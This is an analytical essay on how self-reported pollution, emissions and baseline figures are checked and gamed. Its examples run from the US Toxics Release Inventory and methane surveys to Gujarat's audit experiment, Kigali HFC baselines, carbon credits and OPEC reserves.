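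These thresholds depend on how much of a chemical a plant handles, not how much it releases. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a cleaning solvent a year, of which 8,000 pounds evaporate. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, it can stop reporting. The inventory then shows 8,000 pounds less pollution, although almost as much solvent still reaches the air. Lowering a threshold can make reported pollution rise even when releases have not. J. J. Keller's *§372.25 Thresholds for reporting* (2026) lists a threshold of 75,000 pounds for making or processing a chemical in 1987, the first reporting year. Later cuts to that threshold added plants that had already been polluting.

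The law does not require plants to install instruments to measure their releases. They may use measurements they already have, but most figures are estimates. A plant can multiply its output, or its number of valves, by an emission factor, which is an average rate that engineers have measured elsewhere. It can also use a mass balance, subtracting the amount of a chemical that left in products and waste from the amount that came in. A committee of the US National Academies considered mass balances as a way to check reported releases that nobody had measured directly.

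In a mass balance, a small error in a large quantity can cause a large error in the result. Suppose a plant buys 1,000 tonnes of a solvent and ships 980 tonnes in its products, leaving 20 tonnes unaccounted for. If the purchase and shipment figures could each be 1 per cent too high or too low, the true release could be anything from almost zero to about 40 tonnes.

### Comparing reports with air monitors and digit patterns

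Plants reported large falls in their toxic air emissions during the inventory's early years. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared these falls with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the air had not always improved as much.

This comparison proves little on its own, because a monitor also picks up the chemical from traffic and from plants too small to report. If a factory accounts for 40 per cent of a chemical in the local air, halving its emissions lowers the reading by only 20 per cent. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore added a second test that needs no monitors and uses only the first digit of each reported number.

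In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, low first digits are far more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of figures that begin with the digit d:

Share = log₁₀(1 + 1 ÷ d)

A figure that starts at 100 and grows by 10 per cent a year shows why. It takes eight years to reach 200, but only about a year to go from 900 to 1,000. The table compares the 25 yearly values below 1,000 with the law.

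| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benford's law | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Number of yearly values | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People who invent numbers tend to use the nine digits too evenly. De Marchi and Hamilton found that the digits in reports of lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit the expected pattern, which suggests that some plants reported them inaccurately.

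The pattern can also break when no one has invented a number. A plant may report a small release as a range, and the EPA then enters a midpoint, such as 5 pounds for 1 to 10 or 250 pounds for 11 to 499. This produces extra 5s and 2s.

A more serious weakness is that the test cannot detect figures that are all understated by the same proportion. If every plant halved its true figure, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because the law holds whatever constant the figures are multiplied by. For the same reason, the test would miss an emission factor that is half what it should be. The close fit that later researchers found for the inventory as a whole is therefore weak evidence that the figures are accurate. The test also does not cover plants that never filed.

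Even so, a digit test costs almost nothing and can help a regulator decide where to look. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used one to track reports of lead emissions over time. Beiglou, Gibbs and colleagues (2017), in *Applicability of Benford’s Law to Compliance Assessment of Self-Reported Wastewater Treatment Plant*, applied one to three years of discharge figures. They noted that regulators worried about fraud and thought they were unlikely to catch it.

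*The Toxic Release Inventory: Fact or Fiction?* (Koehler and Spengler, 2007) examined what American aluminium smelters had reported about polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a group of compounds that includes several carcinogens, and concluded that the smelters had under-reported them. The compounds come off the carbon electrodes as fumes, and many escape through roof vents, where they are hard to measure. Poor estimates are therefore at least as likely an explanation as deliberate misreporting.

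### Plants that did not file, and the EPA's own checks

Some plants that should have reported sent nothing. Brehm and Hamilton asked in 1996 whether such plants in Minnesota were ignorant of the law or evading it. Evaders should have something to gain, such as hiding large releases, whereas ignorance is more likely in small firms that rarely deal with regulators. Brehm and Hamilton concluded that ignorance explained more of the violations than evasion did. If so, the plants that didn't report probably account for a smaller share of total pollution than of all plants. However, the study covered only known violators, so it would have missed any that hid successfully.

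EPA staff check the forms they receive for likely errors, contact the plants concerned and sometimes take enforcement action, according to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*. These checks should catch a misplaced decimal point or a figure wildly different from the previous year's. In the 1990s, EPA contractors also visited samples of plants and recalculated their releases, and their totals were generally close to the reported ones. But the contractors worked from the plants' own records and often used the same emission factors, and nobody measured the actual releases. The close match suggests that most plants did their calculations correctly, but it doesn't show that the reported figures matched what the plants released.

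The inventory was still operating in 2026. EPA's *Reporting for TRI Facilities* still lists 1 July as the deadline for the previous year's data, and the agency normally releases a preliminary file two weeks later and a complete one in October. Over the last several years, it has added almost 200 PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, to the inventory.

### Methane leaks that the formulas miss

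Scientists can test emission factors by taking measurements from aircraft flown over the plants. In 2000, scientists flying near Houston found that emissions of ethylene and propylene from petrochemical plants were often more than ten times the reported amounts. Since then, this kind of testing has focused most on methane, the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas.

American oil and gas operators report their methane emissions to the EPA each year through a separate greenhouse gas programme. The agency uses these figures, along with other data and emission factors, in the national inventory that the United States has sent to the UN climate convention. For much of their equipment, operators have traditionally estimated emissions by multiplying the number of items by a standard leak rate.

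Suppose a company has 1,000 well sites and the standard rate is 1 kilogram an hour for each, so it reports 1,000 kilograms an hour. The rate is right for 990 sites, but at each of the other ten a hatch has stuck open and 200 kilograms an hour are escaping. The company followed the instructions exactly, yet its true emissions are 2,990 kilograms an hour, about three times what it reported. Checking the formula against 50 randomly chosen sites might not reveal the error, since there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten would be among them.

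In 2018 Ramón Alvarez and colleagues estimated from ground and aircraft measurements that the US oil and gas industry had emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60 per cent more than the EPA's inventory showed. They thought the inventory's methods missed gas that escapes when equipment malfunctions. In 2024 Evan Sherwin and colleagues published an analysis of nearly a million aerial measurements of sites in six regions that produced about half of the country's onshore oil and 29 per cent of its gas. They found that about 3 per cent of the gas was escaping, roughly three times the government's estimate. In most of their surveys, fewer than 2 per cent of well sites released more than half of the methane from well sites.

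The Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for tighter methane rules, flew its own instrument over most of the main producing areas in 2023 and put emissions at more than four times the EPA's figure. These multiples differ partly because the teams covered different places and years. In Sherwin's data, the loss ranged from under 1 per cent of production in one survey to almost 10 per cent in another. An aircraft also measures a leak only briefly, so analysts must estimate how long the leak lasted. But the three teams used different methods, and all found much more methane than the official figures showed.

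Most of this shortfall is probably due to poor emission factors and equipment failures that the formulas leave out. A few operators may also have known about large leaks and kept reporting the standard rate. The problem extends beyond the United States. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that methane emissions from the world's energy sector were about 80 per cent higher than governments had reported to the UN.

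In 2024 the EPA changed its rules so that operators would have to report very large leaks individually, including those that outsiders had detected. In September 2025 it proposed ending the greenhouse gas reporting programme for most industries and suspending it for oil and gas until 2034. Under the proposal, outsiders could still measure methane from aircraft but would have no company figures to compare with their measurements.

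### When a plant hires its own auditor

Regulators can have outsiders check doubtful figures. Since 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's waste water and boiler chimney, and sends the results to the state regulator.

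The regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it hardly used them, even though an auditor who files a false report can lose its licence under the rules. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480), so many auditors can't have taken all the samples whose results they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and divided them at random. The 240 control plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the researchers changed the system in 2009 and 2010:

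- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced and repeated about a fifth of the readings, usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

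Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of the control plants, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports under each system with the engineers' readings.

| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | According to auditors | According to the engineers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
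| Control plants | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Plants under the new system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system thus removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Random error can't explain such a one-sided difference in the control group. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit. For dust in chimney gases, 73 per cent of their readings at control plants were between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Someone inventing a figure would have reason to put it just inside the limit, because it would show compliance without looking too good.

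This is unusually clear evidence of false reporting and its cause. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the change in incentives, not simply from recruiting more honest or skilful auditors.

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. (A standard deviation measures how far readings typically are from their average.) But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

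Plants far above the limit made most of the cuts in pollution, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the regulator's penalties. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or had its electricity cut off in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have led plants to pollute less where they had reason to fear a penalty.

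The estimate of 0.21 depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. The researchers believe the high readings are genuine because these plants had histories of violations. The effect on pollution is still much less certain than the effect on reports.

The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who pays the auditor, because the researchers introduced most of the changes together. Each change would probably have been weak on its own. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get business. A higher fee without repeat visits would give a dishonest auditor more profit for the same invented numbers. An auditor assigned at random could still take a bribe if nobody checked. There is some separate evidence on pay for accuracy, which began in the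 second year. Auditors under the new system then reported pollution about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than before, with no similar jump at control plants.

About 30 per cent of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, and the dirtiest may have been among them. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers who repeated the readings might also have become corrupt over a longer period. The researchers estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 a plant and, more tentatively, the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

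Few other audit systems have followed. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Companies choose the accountants who check their books, and developers of carbon-credit projects usually choose the firms that verify them.

### Chinese power-plant monitors against a satellite

China requires large polluters to install instruments in their chimneys that automatically record pollution every hour, and since late 2013 more than 14,000 firms have had to publish the hourly readings online. Outsiders still have to trust the plants, because the plants run the instruments, even though automatic recording seems to avoid the problem of dishonest auditors.

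On 1 July 2014, existing coal power plants in China had to meet a tighter limit on sulphur dioxide. It fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places and to 50 in "key regions", which are heavily polluted and densely populated. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the plants' readings with measurements from a NASA satellite. The satellite can't separate one chimney from its neighbours, so they used 35 plants that each had at least half of the coal-power capacity within 35 kilometres. They calculated changes on a logarithmic scale, which convert to these percentages:

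| | New limit (mg/m³) | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions | 50 | −40% | No significant change |

A satellite reading should fall by less than a chimney reading, because the air around a plant also contains sulphur dioxide from other sources. The results for the other regions are therefore roughly consistent with accurate chimney readings. In the key regions, where the limit was strictest, the plants reported the largest improvement, but the satellite detected none.

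Karplus and colleagues call manipulation "plausible", and several details support this. Penalties for falsifying data had been lower than penalties for exceeding the limit. In the key regions, plants sometimes stopped sending data for a few weeks, saying that their pollution controls had broken down, and reported much better compliance when the readings resumed. The researchers also found no sign that nearby factories had started to pollute more, which could have masked a real improvement in the satellite data.

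Plants could also have produced the discrepancy without falsifying any reading, by shifting work to boilers that had no monitor. The discrepancy in the key regions rests on only 190 monthly observations, probably from fewer than ten plants, so its size is uncertain. Many plants there did report violations, and only about half of the hourly readings in the months after the deadline were within the new limit. If most managers had been inventing figures, they would surely have invented ones that met the limit. The most likely explanation is that some plants falsified or withheld readings while others reported their violations.

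### Cleaner air on monitoring days

An accurate reading can still mislead if people know when it will be taken. Volkswagen exploited this with software that recognised an emissions test and made the car run cleaner until the test ended. Air-quality monitoring in American states and cities offers a similar opportunity. To save money, they run many of their monitors for fine particles and dust on only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead.

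*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite images to compare particle pollution on sampling days and other days around monitors that sampled once every six days. Pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on sampling days. The gap is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends, but it exceeded 7 per cent when a county had recently come close to the federal limit. It disappeared when a monitor closed, and it did not occur around monitors that sampled every day. Neither the weather nor ordinary business follows a six-day cycle, so deliberate timing is by far the best explanation.

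A county that breaks the limit faces costly restrictions on its factories and can lose federal money for roads, so its officials have a strong interest in low readings. Zou found that cities were 10 per cent more likely on sampling days to issue a public air-quality warning and ask people to pollute less. This suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts, though it doesn't show which factories took part. Large gaps were especially likely in counties with many wood-products plants, which often run below full capacity and can postpone work.

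The error in this case lies in treating the sampling days as typical, so nobody had to falsify a number. An inspector who tested the monitor or repeated its measurement on the same day would have found nothing wrong. Daily sampling would remove the opportunity to exploit the schedule, but it costs about $41,000 a year for each site, compared with $21,000 for sampling one day in six. Random dates would be harder to exploit, but the EPA judged them too expensive to administer.

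Even a monitor that runs every day can go offline when that suits its operator. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 American monitors stopped recording on days when local officials had forecast bad air. A monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on such days. The researchers also found clusters of monitors that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas.

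The EPA's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, examined the same problem in a September 2025 report. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), fine-particle pollution was about 4 per cent higher when some daily monitors were down, and 9 per cent higher on the days when monitors that sample every third day were off. These averages are weaker evidence of intent than the link with forecasts that Mu and colleagues found, because wildfire smoke can both pollute the air and clog a monitor's filter.

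## What happens when reported figures set allowances or payments

American counties that cleaned their air on sampling days wanted low readings because they had to stay under a fixed limit. But when regulators will use reported figures to set a later limit or payment, a country or firm gains from a high figure in the baseline years and a low one afterwards. The public formula for the Kigali Amendment's limits on HFC refrigerants shows how large this gain can be.

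### What one extra tonne is worth

The Amendment divides developing countries into two groups. For the first group, which includes China, Brazil and most of the others, the formula is:

Baseline = average HFC consumption in 2020–2022 + 65% of the HCFC baseline

HCFCs are the refrigerants that HFCs replaced. Countries had set their HCFC baselines years earlier, from consumption in 2009 and 2010, so a government could still influence only the three HFC figures. All quantities are in tonnes of CO2e.

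The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes a schedule that starts with limits from 2024 and ends with an 80 per cent cut by 2045. The Amendment itself sets three steps in between. An extra tonne reported for one of the baseline years raises the three-year average, and therefore the baseline, by a third of a tonne. The table shows the total extra allowance that results.

| Years | Limit as a share of the baseline | Number of years | Extra permitted consumption (tonnes) |
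|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 100% | 5 | 1.67 |
| 2029–2034 | 90% | 6 | 1.80 |
| 2035–2039 | 70% | 5 | 1.17 |
| 2040–2044 | 50% | 5 | 0.83 |
| **Total** | | **21** | **5.47** |

One extra tonne reported thus permits about 5.5 more tonnes of consumption by the end of 2044, and a fifteenth of a tonne in every later year. The extra allowance has no value to a country that would never have reached its limit, but few governments could have been sure in 2020 that they would stay below theirs. The Protocol's aid fund also bases the size of its grants to many small countries on their consumption in the baseline years.

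The second group has ten members, including India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Their baseline years are 2024 to 2026, and their limits start in 2028. On their slower schedule, each extra tonne reported in a baseline year adds about 5.3 tonnes to their total allowances by the end of 2046.

### False figures and real stockpiles

Suppose a country imports all of the 100 tonnes of HFCs it uses each year. Its government could report 130 tonnes for 2022 instead of 100. The baseline would rise by 10 tonnes, but the exporting countries' records might expose the false figure.

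Importers could also actually bring in 130 tonnes in 2022, store 30, and import only 70 in 2023, before the limits start. This would raise the baseline by the same 10 tonnes and permit 164 extra tonnes by 2044, at the cost of storing 30 tonnes for a year. The records would all match and the report would be correct, because imports in storage still count as consumption. To detect the stockpiling, an auditor would have to count the cylinders in the warehouses or notice the dip in 2023.

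According to the Secretariat's review of the Amendment, HFC production and consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023, the first year after the first group's baseline period. Either stockpiling or an early switch to other refrigerants would produce that pattern. Chinese manufacturers had a particular reason to produce more in 2020–2022 because they expected their government to allocate production quotas according to output in those years. Market analysts widely attributed the low HFC prices of the period to this competition for quotas. If they were right, manufacturers did produce much of the extra gas reported for those years.

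The pandemic lowered some baselines, leaving countries that imported unusually little in 2020 and 2021 with low limits. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records that the Protocol's members adopted a decision on this problem in 2023. The Implementation Committee has used that decision to put off judging Saint Lucia, whose 2024 consumption was 25 per cent over its limit. Saint Lucia's baseline figures may be correct but still a poor guide to what the country normally needs.

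### Requests to change the baseline

EIA (2025) examined 122 countries that had recent consumption figures and either an HFC baseline or data for the baseline years. Fourteen had reported consuming more than their baseline. A government in this position can import less or review its data for the baseline years.

Thirteen countries appear in the lists of revision requests that the Secretariat published in August 2025 and August 2026, and 12 of them wanted a higher HFC average. This doesn't prove exaggeration, because a government has a reason to search its files when its baseline is too low but not when it is too high. Even if all 12 requests are truthful, though, correcting mainly the low figures raises the world total. Côte d'Ivoire, for instance, left in place figures that it had called inflated.

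The Ozone Secretariat gives the figures behind the four requests that the Committee considered in 2026. The last column multiplies the change in the baseline by 16.4, which is the sum of the yearly limits from 2024 to 2044, each expressed as a share of the baseline.

| Country | Average HFC figure, as reported (tonnes CO2e) | Average requested | Change in permitted consumption by 2044 |
|---|---|---|---|
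| Mali | 79,633 | 1,173,597 | +17.9 million |
| Armenia | 326,203 | 592,421 | +4.4 million |
| Somalia (2022 only) | 348,650 | 949,474 | +3.3 million |
| Belize | 444,384 | 105,271 | −5.6 million |

Mali wants to raise its three earlier figures about fifteenfold on average. It reported consuming 1,571,571 tonnes in 2025, nearly four times its limit of 399,935. The later figures support the request, even though it looks self-serving. Unless Mali's consumption rose almost seventeenfold between 2022 and 2024, the earlier figures were far too low. Mali also had no reason to overstate its consumption in 2024 and 2025, because that would put it further over its limit.

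The size of the request also makes the direction of the correction credible, though not the exact amounts. Subtracting the reported HFC average from Mali's limit leaves about 320,000 tonnes for the HCFC part of the formula. If the members accepted the new figures in full, the limit would be about 1,494,000 tonnes, and Mali would still have exceeded it by 19 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025. Someone inventing figures to escape a breach would presumably have chosen larger ones. In August 2026 the Committee was still considering the case.

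Belize asked to correct its 2021 figure from 1,137,903 tonnes to 112,035. The original figure was about ten times those for 2020 and 2022, which suggests a clerical error, perhaps an extra digit. The correction initially lowers Belize's permitted consumption by a third of a million tonnes a year, and the Committee recommended that the members approve it.

In 2025, Nigeria asked to raise its baseline from 15.2 to 25.0 million tonnes, according to the Ozone Secretariat. It consumed 24.0 million tonnes in 2024, which is 58 per cent above the existing baseline but 4 per cent below the proposed one. The revision would also permit about 161 million more tonnes by 2044, nine times as much as Mali's request. Nigeria's ozone unit had originally worked without customs data, so a large correction is plausible. The Committee recommended approving the request.

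### What a government has to prove

The rules for these reviews date from 2001 and 2003. A government must identify the years whose figures it considers wrong, explain the error, and show why the new figures are better. It must also describe how it collected and checked the new figures. Besides the usual invoices and customs papers, it can submit surveys of firms and documents from its trading partners.

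A government that requests a higher limit may not get one. Guinea's 2024 consumption was slightly over its limit, and in 2025 it asked for a baseline that would have put that consumption within the limit, but its invoices covered only part of the figures it proposed. By August 2026 the Secretariat no longer listed the request as pending, and Guinea's baseline was about 28,000 tonnes lower than a year earlier.

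For years outside the baseline period, an explanatory note is enough. Four countries that had reported too much HFC consumption for 2024 later lowered their figures, and all four ended up within their limits:

| Tonnes CO2e | First figure | Corrected figure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eritrea | 169,266 | 169,245 | 169,249 |
| Mozambique | 1,184,182 | 652,110 | 655,255 |
| Namibia | 916,622 | 600,368 | 774,924 |
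| Uganda | 94,318 | 35,728 | 39,432 |

Eritrea's correction is about one cylinder of refrigerant and leaves it 4 tonnes under its limit. Mozambique cut its figure by 45 per cent, which put it half a per cent under its limit. Four countries are too few to establish whether corrected figures cluster just inside the limit, as the readings from Gujarat's auditors did, and two of the four finished well below their limits. The corrections may all be accurate. Even so, the lighter rules let a government lower a figure that puts it in breach with less evidence than it would need to raise the limit itself.

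### Free allowances in the EU carbon market

The European Union's carbon market is a better-documented case of generous baselines. Each factory or power station in the scheme has to hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, governments gave away nearly all the allowances. They had only months to divide them among more than 10,000 sites and had few verified records of past emissions, so they relied heavily on figures from the firms and on growth forecasts.

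The first verified emissions figures, for 2005, came out in spring 2006 and were lower than the number of allowances. The allowance price halved within days, from about €30. By late 2007 it was close to zero, because nobody could carry a first-phase allowance into the next phase.

In *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (2008), Denny Ellerman and Barbara Buchner calculated that emissions in 2005 and 2006 were about 3 per cent below the allowances. They warned that a surplus alone doesn't prove that governments gave out too many, because firms may have cut their emissions in response to the price. To separate the two, an analyst has to estimate what firms would have emitted without the market.

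In *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, Barry Anderson and Corrado Di Maria (2011) used earlier industrial emissions to estimate what emissions would have been without the carbon market. Over the three years, they found about 280 million excess allowances and 247 million tonnes of genuine cuts. They also found about 107 million tonnes of "emissions inflation", meaning emissions above the estimated level. They suggest that uncertainty about future rules might explain this inflation. A firm that expects this year's emissions to determine its next allocation has a reason to emit more.

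These figures are rough because they depend on a model of events that never happened. They also don't measure how many of the 280 million allowances came from exaggerated reports. There could have been a surplus even if every firm had told the truth, because governments wanted to protect their own industries and often overestimated growth.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

The UN's Clean Development Mechanism rewarded emission cuts in developing countries, including the destruction of HFC-23, a waste gas from HCFC-22 factories. Firms earned one credit for each tonne of CO2-equivalent they avoided and sold the credits to companies and governments in richer countries. Destroying HFC-23 was extremely profitable because the scheme counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

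Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and 3 per cent as much HFC-23 as waste. Burning those 300 tonnes of HFC-23 earns 3.5 million credits, or €35 million at €10 each. If engineers adjusted the process to halve the waste, the factory would lose €17.5 million a year in credits. Michael Wara estimated in *Is the global carbon market working?* (2007) that buyers would pay up to €4.7 billion for HFC-23 credits by 2012, although destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. He calculated that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant.

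The scheme's designers had foreseen this danger and limited credits to the amount of HCFC-22 a plant had made before the scheme and to its earlier waste rate, with a ceiling of 3 per cent. These limits stopped plants from expanding indefinitely but gave them no reason to reduce their waste rate. Lambert Schneider examined the plants' monitoring reports in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) and found that some plants had produced less HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22 during periods when they could not claim credits for it. These plants evidently knew how to make less waste.

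Russian plants in a related scheme provide a clearer test because their rules changed. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015) examined them in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*. (SF6 is an insulating gas and a potent greenhouse gas.) Every project increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits by generating more. Technical problems are unlikely to explain an increase at every plant just when the extra gas became valuable.

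The error was to assume that the gas would have existed without the payment, and it could occur without anyone falsifying a measurement. A meter on the pipe to the incinerator would have confirmed each tonne, and an honest auditor would have signed the report. If a plant made extra waste gas and burned all of it, the burning itself left the air no worse off, but the damage came when a buyer used the credits to justify its own emissions.

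### Forest credits and matched areas

For forest credits, the baseline is a prediction of how much forest would disappear without protection. A project developer makes the prediction, measures how much forest does disappear, and sells credits for the difference. Under the rules that most of these projects followed, the developer also chose the region and method used for the prediction, and a higher predicted loss meant more credits.

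Researchers can later test the prediction against unprotected forest that closely resembled the project area before the project started, with similar past clearing, soils and distance from roads. If the prediction was sound, these matched areas should lose forest at about the predicted rate.

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West et al., 2023) applied this test to 26 projects in six countries and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. Developers of 18 projects with enough information had expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020, but West's team could link only 5.4 million, about 6 per cent, to real reductions.

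Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) reported a more favourable result in *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*. They compared 40 projects with matched forest and found that deforestation was 47 per cent lower inside the projects during the first five years. The two results are compatible. For example, if a developer predicts that 5 per cent of a forest will disappear each year, but matched areas lose 1 per cent and the project loses half a per cent, the project has halved deforestation. Yet it can claim credits for 4.5 percentage points of avoided loss when it has achieved half a point, so eight ninths of its credits have no basis.

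Verra, the organisation that certifies most forest credits, and several project developers objected to the way West's team chose its comparison areas. Their objection is valid in principle, because developers may pick forests that face an unusual threat, such as a planned road, which past clearing would not reveal. The comparison areas would then understate how much clearing the project prevented. That could explain part of the gap, but such threats would have to be remarkably common to account for 94 per cent of the expected credits.

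### OPEC's stated reserves

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) began to limit its members' production in 1982, and the members discussed using oil reserves as one basis for setting each member's share. In *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998), the petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère pointed out that six members had raised their reported reserves by between 42 and 197 per cent in the late 1980s. Campbell and Laherrère said the members did this only to gain larger quotas.

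Their evidence is circumstantial but substantial. Abu Dhabi's reported oil reserves rose from 31 to 92 billion barrels in one year and Iraq's from 47 to exactly 100 billion, though neither had made discoveries on that scale. Several countries then reported almost the same reserves year after year while pumping billions of barrels. In 2006 the newsletter *Petroleum Intelligence Weekly* reported that internal Kuwaiti records listed about half of the official reserves.

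Part of the increase has an innocent explanation. Until the 1970s, foreign companies ran most of these fields and had reasons to report cautiously. National oil companies later included oil that their predecessors had left out, and better technology made more of it recoverable. OPEC never published a formula for converting reserves into quotas, so nobody can calculate what a false barrel was worth the way they can for a tonne of HFCs. A government that overstated its reserves may simply have wanted to look richer than its neighbour or more creditworthy.

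Outside checks were late and limited. In 2019 the Saudi government announced that a Texas consultancy, DeGolyer and MacNaughton, had certified about 263 billion barrels of oil reserves for the state oil company. This supports the Saudi figure, although the company being audited chose and paid the auditor, and it doesn't cover Iraq or Kuwait. It is plausible that countries inflated their reserves to gain larger quotas, but the public evidence can't show whether they did this or honestly revised their estimates.

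### Changing the rules that reward a high figure

The simplest remedy is to choose baseline years that have already ended when negotiations start. Developed countries' HFC baselines mostly use 2011 to 2013, several years before the 2016 agreement, so no one could import extra gas to raise them. Developing countries resisted such early dates because global HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, and an old baseline would have held them to the amount they used before most of their people had air conditioning. Later baseline years gave them a fairer limit, but also gave every government and importer more than three years' notice of which years would count.

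When a baseline is calculated from past years, a country can no longer raise it by stockpiling, but it can still report false figures. Azerbaijan ratified the Kigali Amendment in November 2025 and had until May 2026 to report its HFC consumption for 2011, 2012 and 2013. By late August it had not done so. Unless officials can rely on customs entries made at the time, they will compile the figures knowing how much each reported tonne adds to the country's allowance.

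A benchmark goes further by ignoring the firm's own past emissions, so a plant that polluted more does not get more allowances. Since 2013 the EU has based most free allowances for industry on the average emissions per unit of output of the cleanest tenth of plants making the same product, multiplied by each plant's output. The board of the UN credit scheme took a similar step in 2011, when it lowered the maximum waste rate for HFC-23 projects' claims to 1 per cent.

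Companies can still manipulate output. Under the EU's rules after 2013, a plant lost half its allowances if production fell below half its historical level. Frédéric Branger and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations, and Activity Level Thresholds*, found that cement companies had shifted production between plants to keep more of them above that threshold. A whole country's refrigerant limit would also be hard to set by benchmark, because needs vary with climate, wealth and population.

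Independent data help most where someone other than the reporting party already holds them. Satellites, for example, record forest loss without the developer's cooperation. In 2023 Verra introduced a method under which developers no longer supply the regional deforestation data or make the deforestation prediction from which they profit, though that prediction remains uncertain.

For refrigerants, the nearest equivalent is the exporting countries' records. The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026) includes a proposal from Australia, Canada, the EU, Norway and Switzerland that would have asked every party to name the source of its imports, partly so that the Secretariat could find mismatches with what exporters report. The proposal also encouraged governments to cross-check firms' reports against customs data automatically.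 African countries proposed tools for tracking shipments and a study of open-source licensing software that could be linked to customs systems.

Neither proposal became a decision. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the members adopted 22 decisions at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026 but could not agree on licensing and data reporting, even on voluntary tools. They will return to the subject in 2027, after the baseline years for India and the rest of the second group have ended. By then, customs officers will no longer be able to count what importers brought in and stored.

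## Telling weak capacity from deliberate deception

A government may report a wrong baseline figure because it wants a larger allowance or because its importers have lost their invoices. The two causes need different remedies, because training does nothing for an official who already knows the true figure and a penalty does little for a ministry with one ozone officer and no customs codes. Since the early 1990s, lawyers and political scientists have disagreed about which cause is more common.

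### Two accounts of why governments fall short

Chayes and Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments seldom break treaties on purpose and that most failures have other causes. Treaty language is often ambiguous. The Soviet Union, for example, had promised to build its early-warning radars "along the periphery" of its territory, and put some of them up to 400 kilometres from the border. Many governments also lack the laws, staff and money to control private firms, and large economic changes take years. Political scientists call this the managerial account because it treats a failure as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish.

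The gaps in early reporting under the Montreal Protocol are consistent with weak capacity. Four years after governments signed the treaty, only about half the members had fully reported their CFC consumption. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report fully without technical help.

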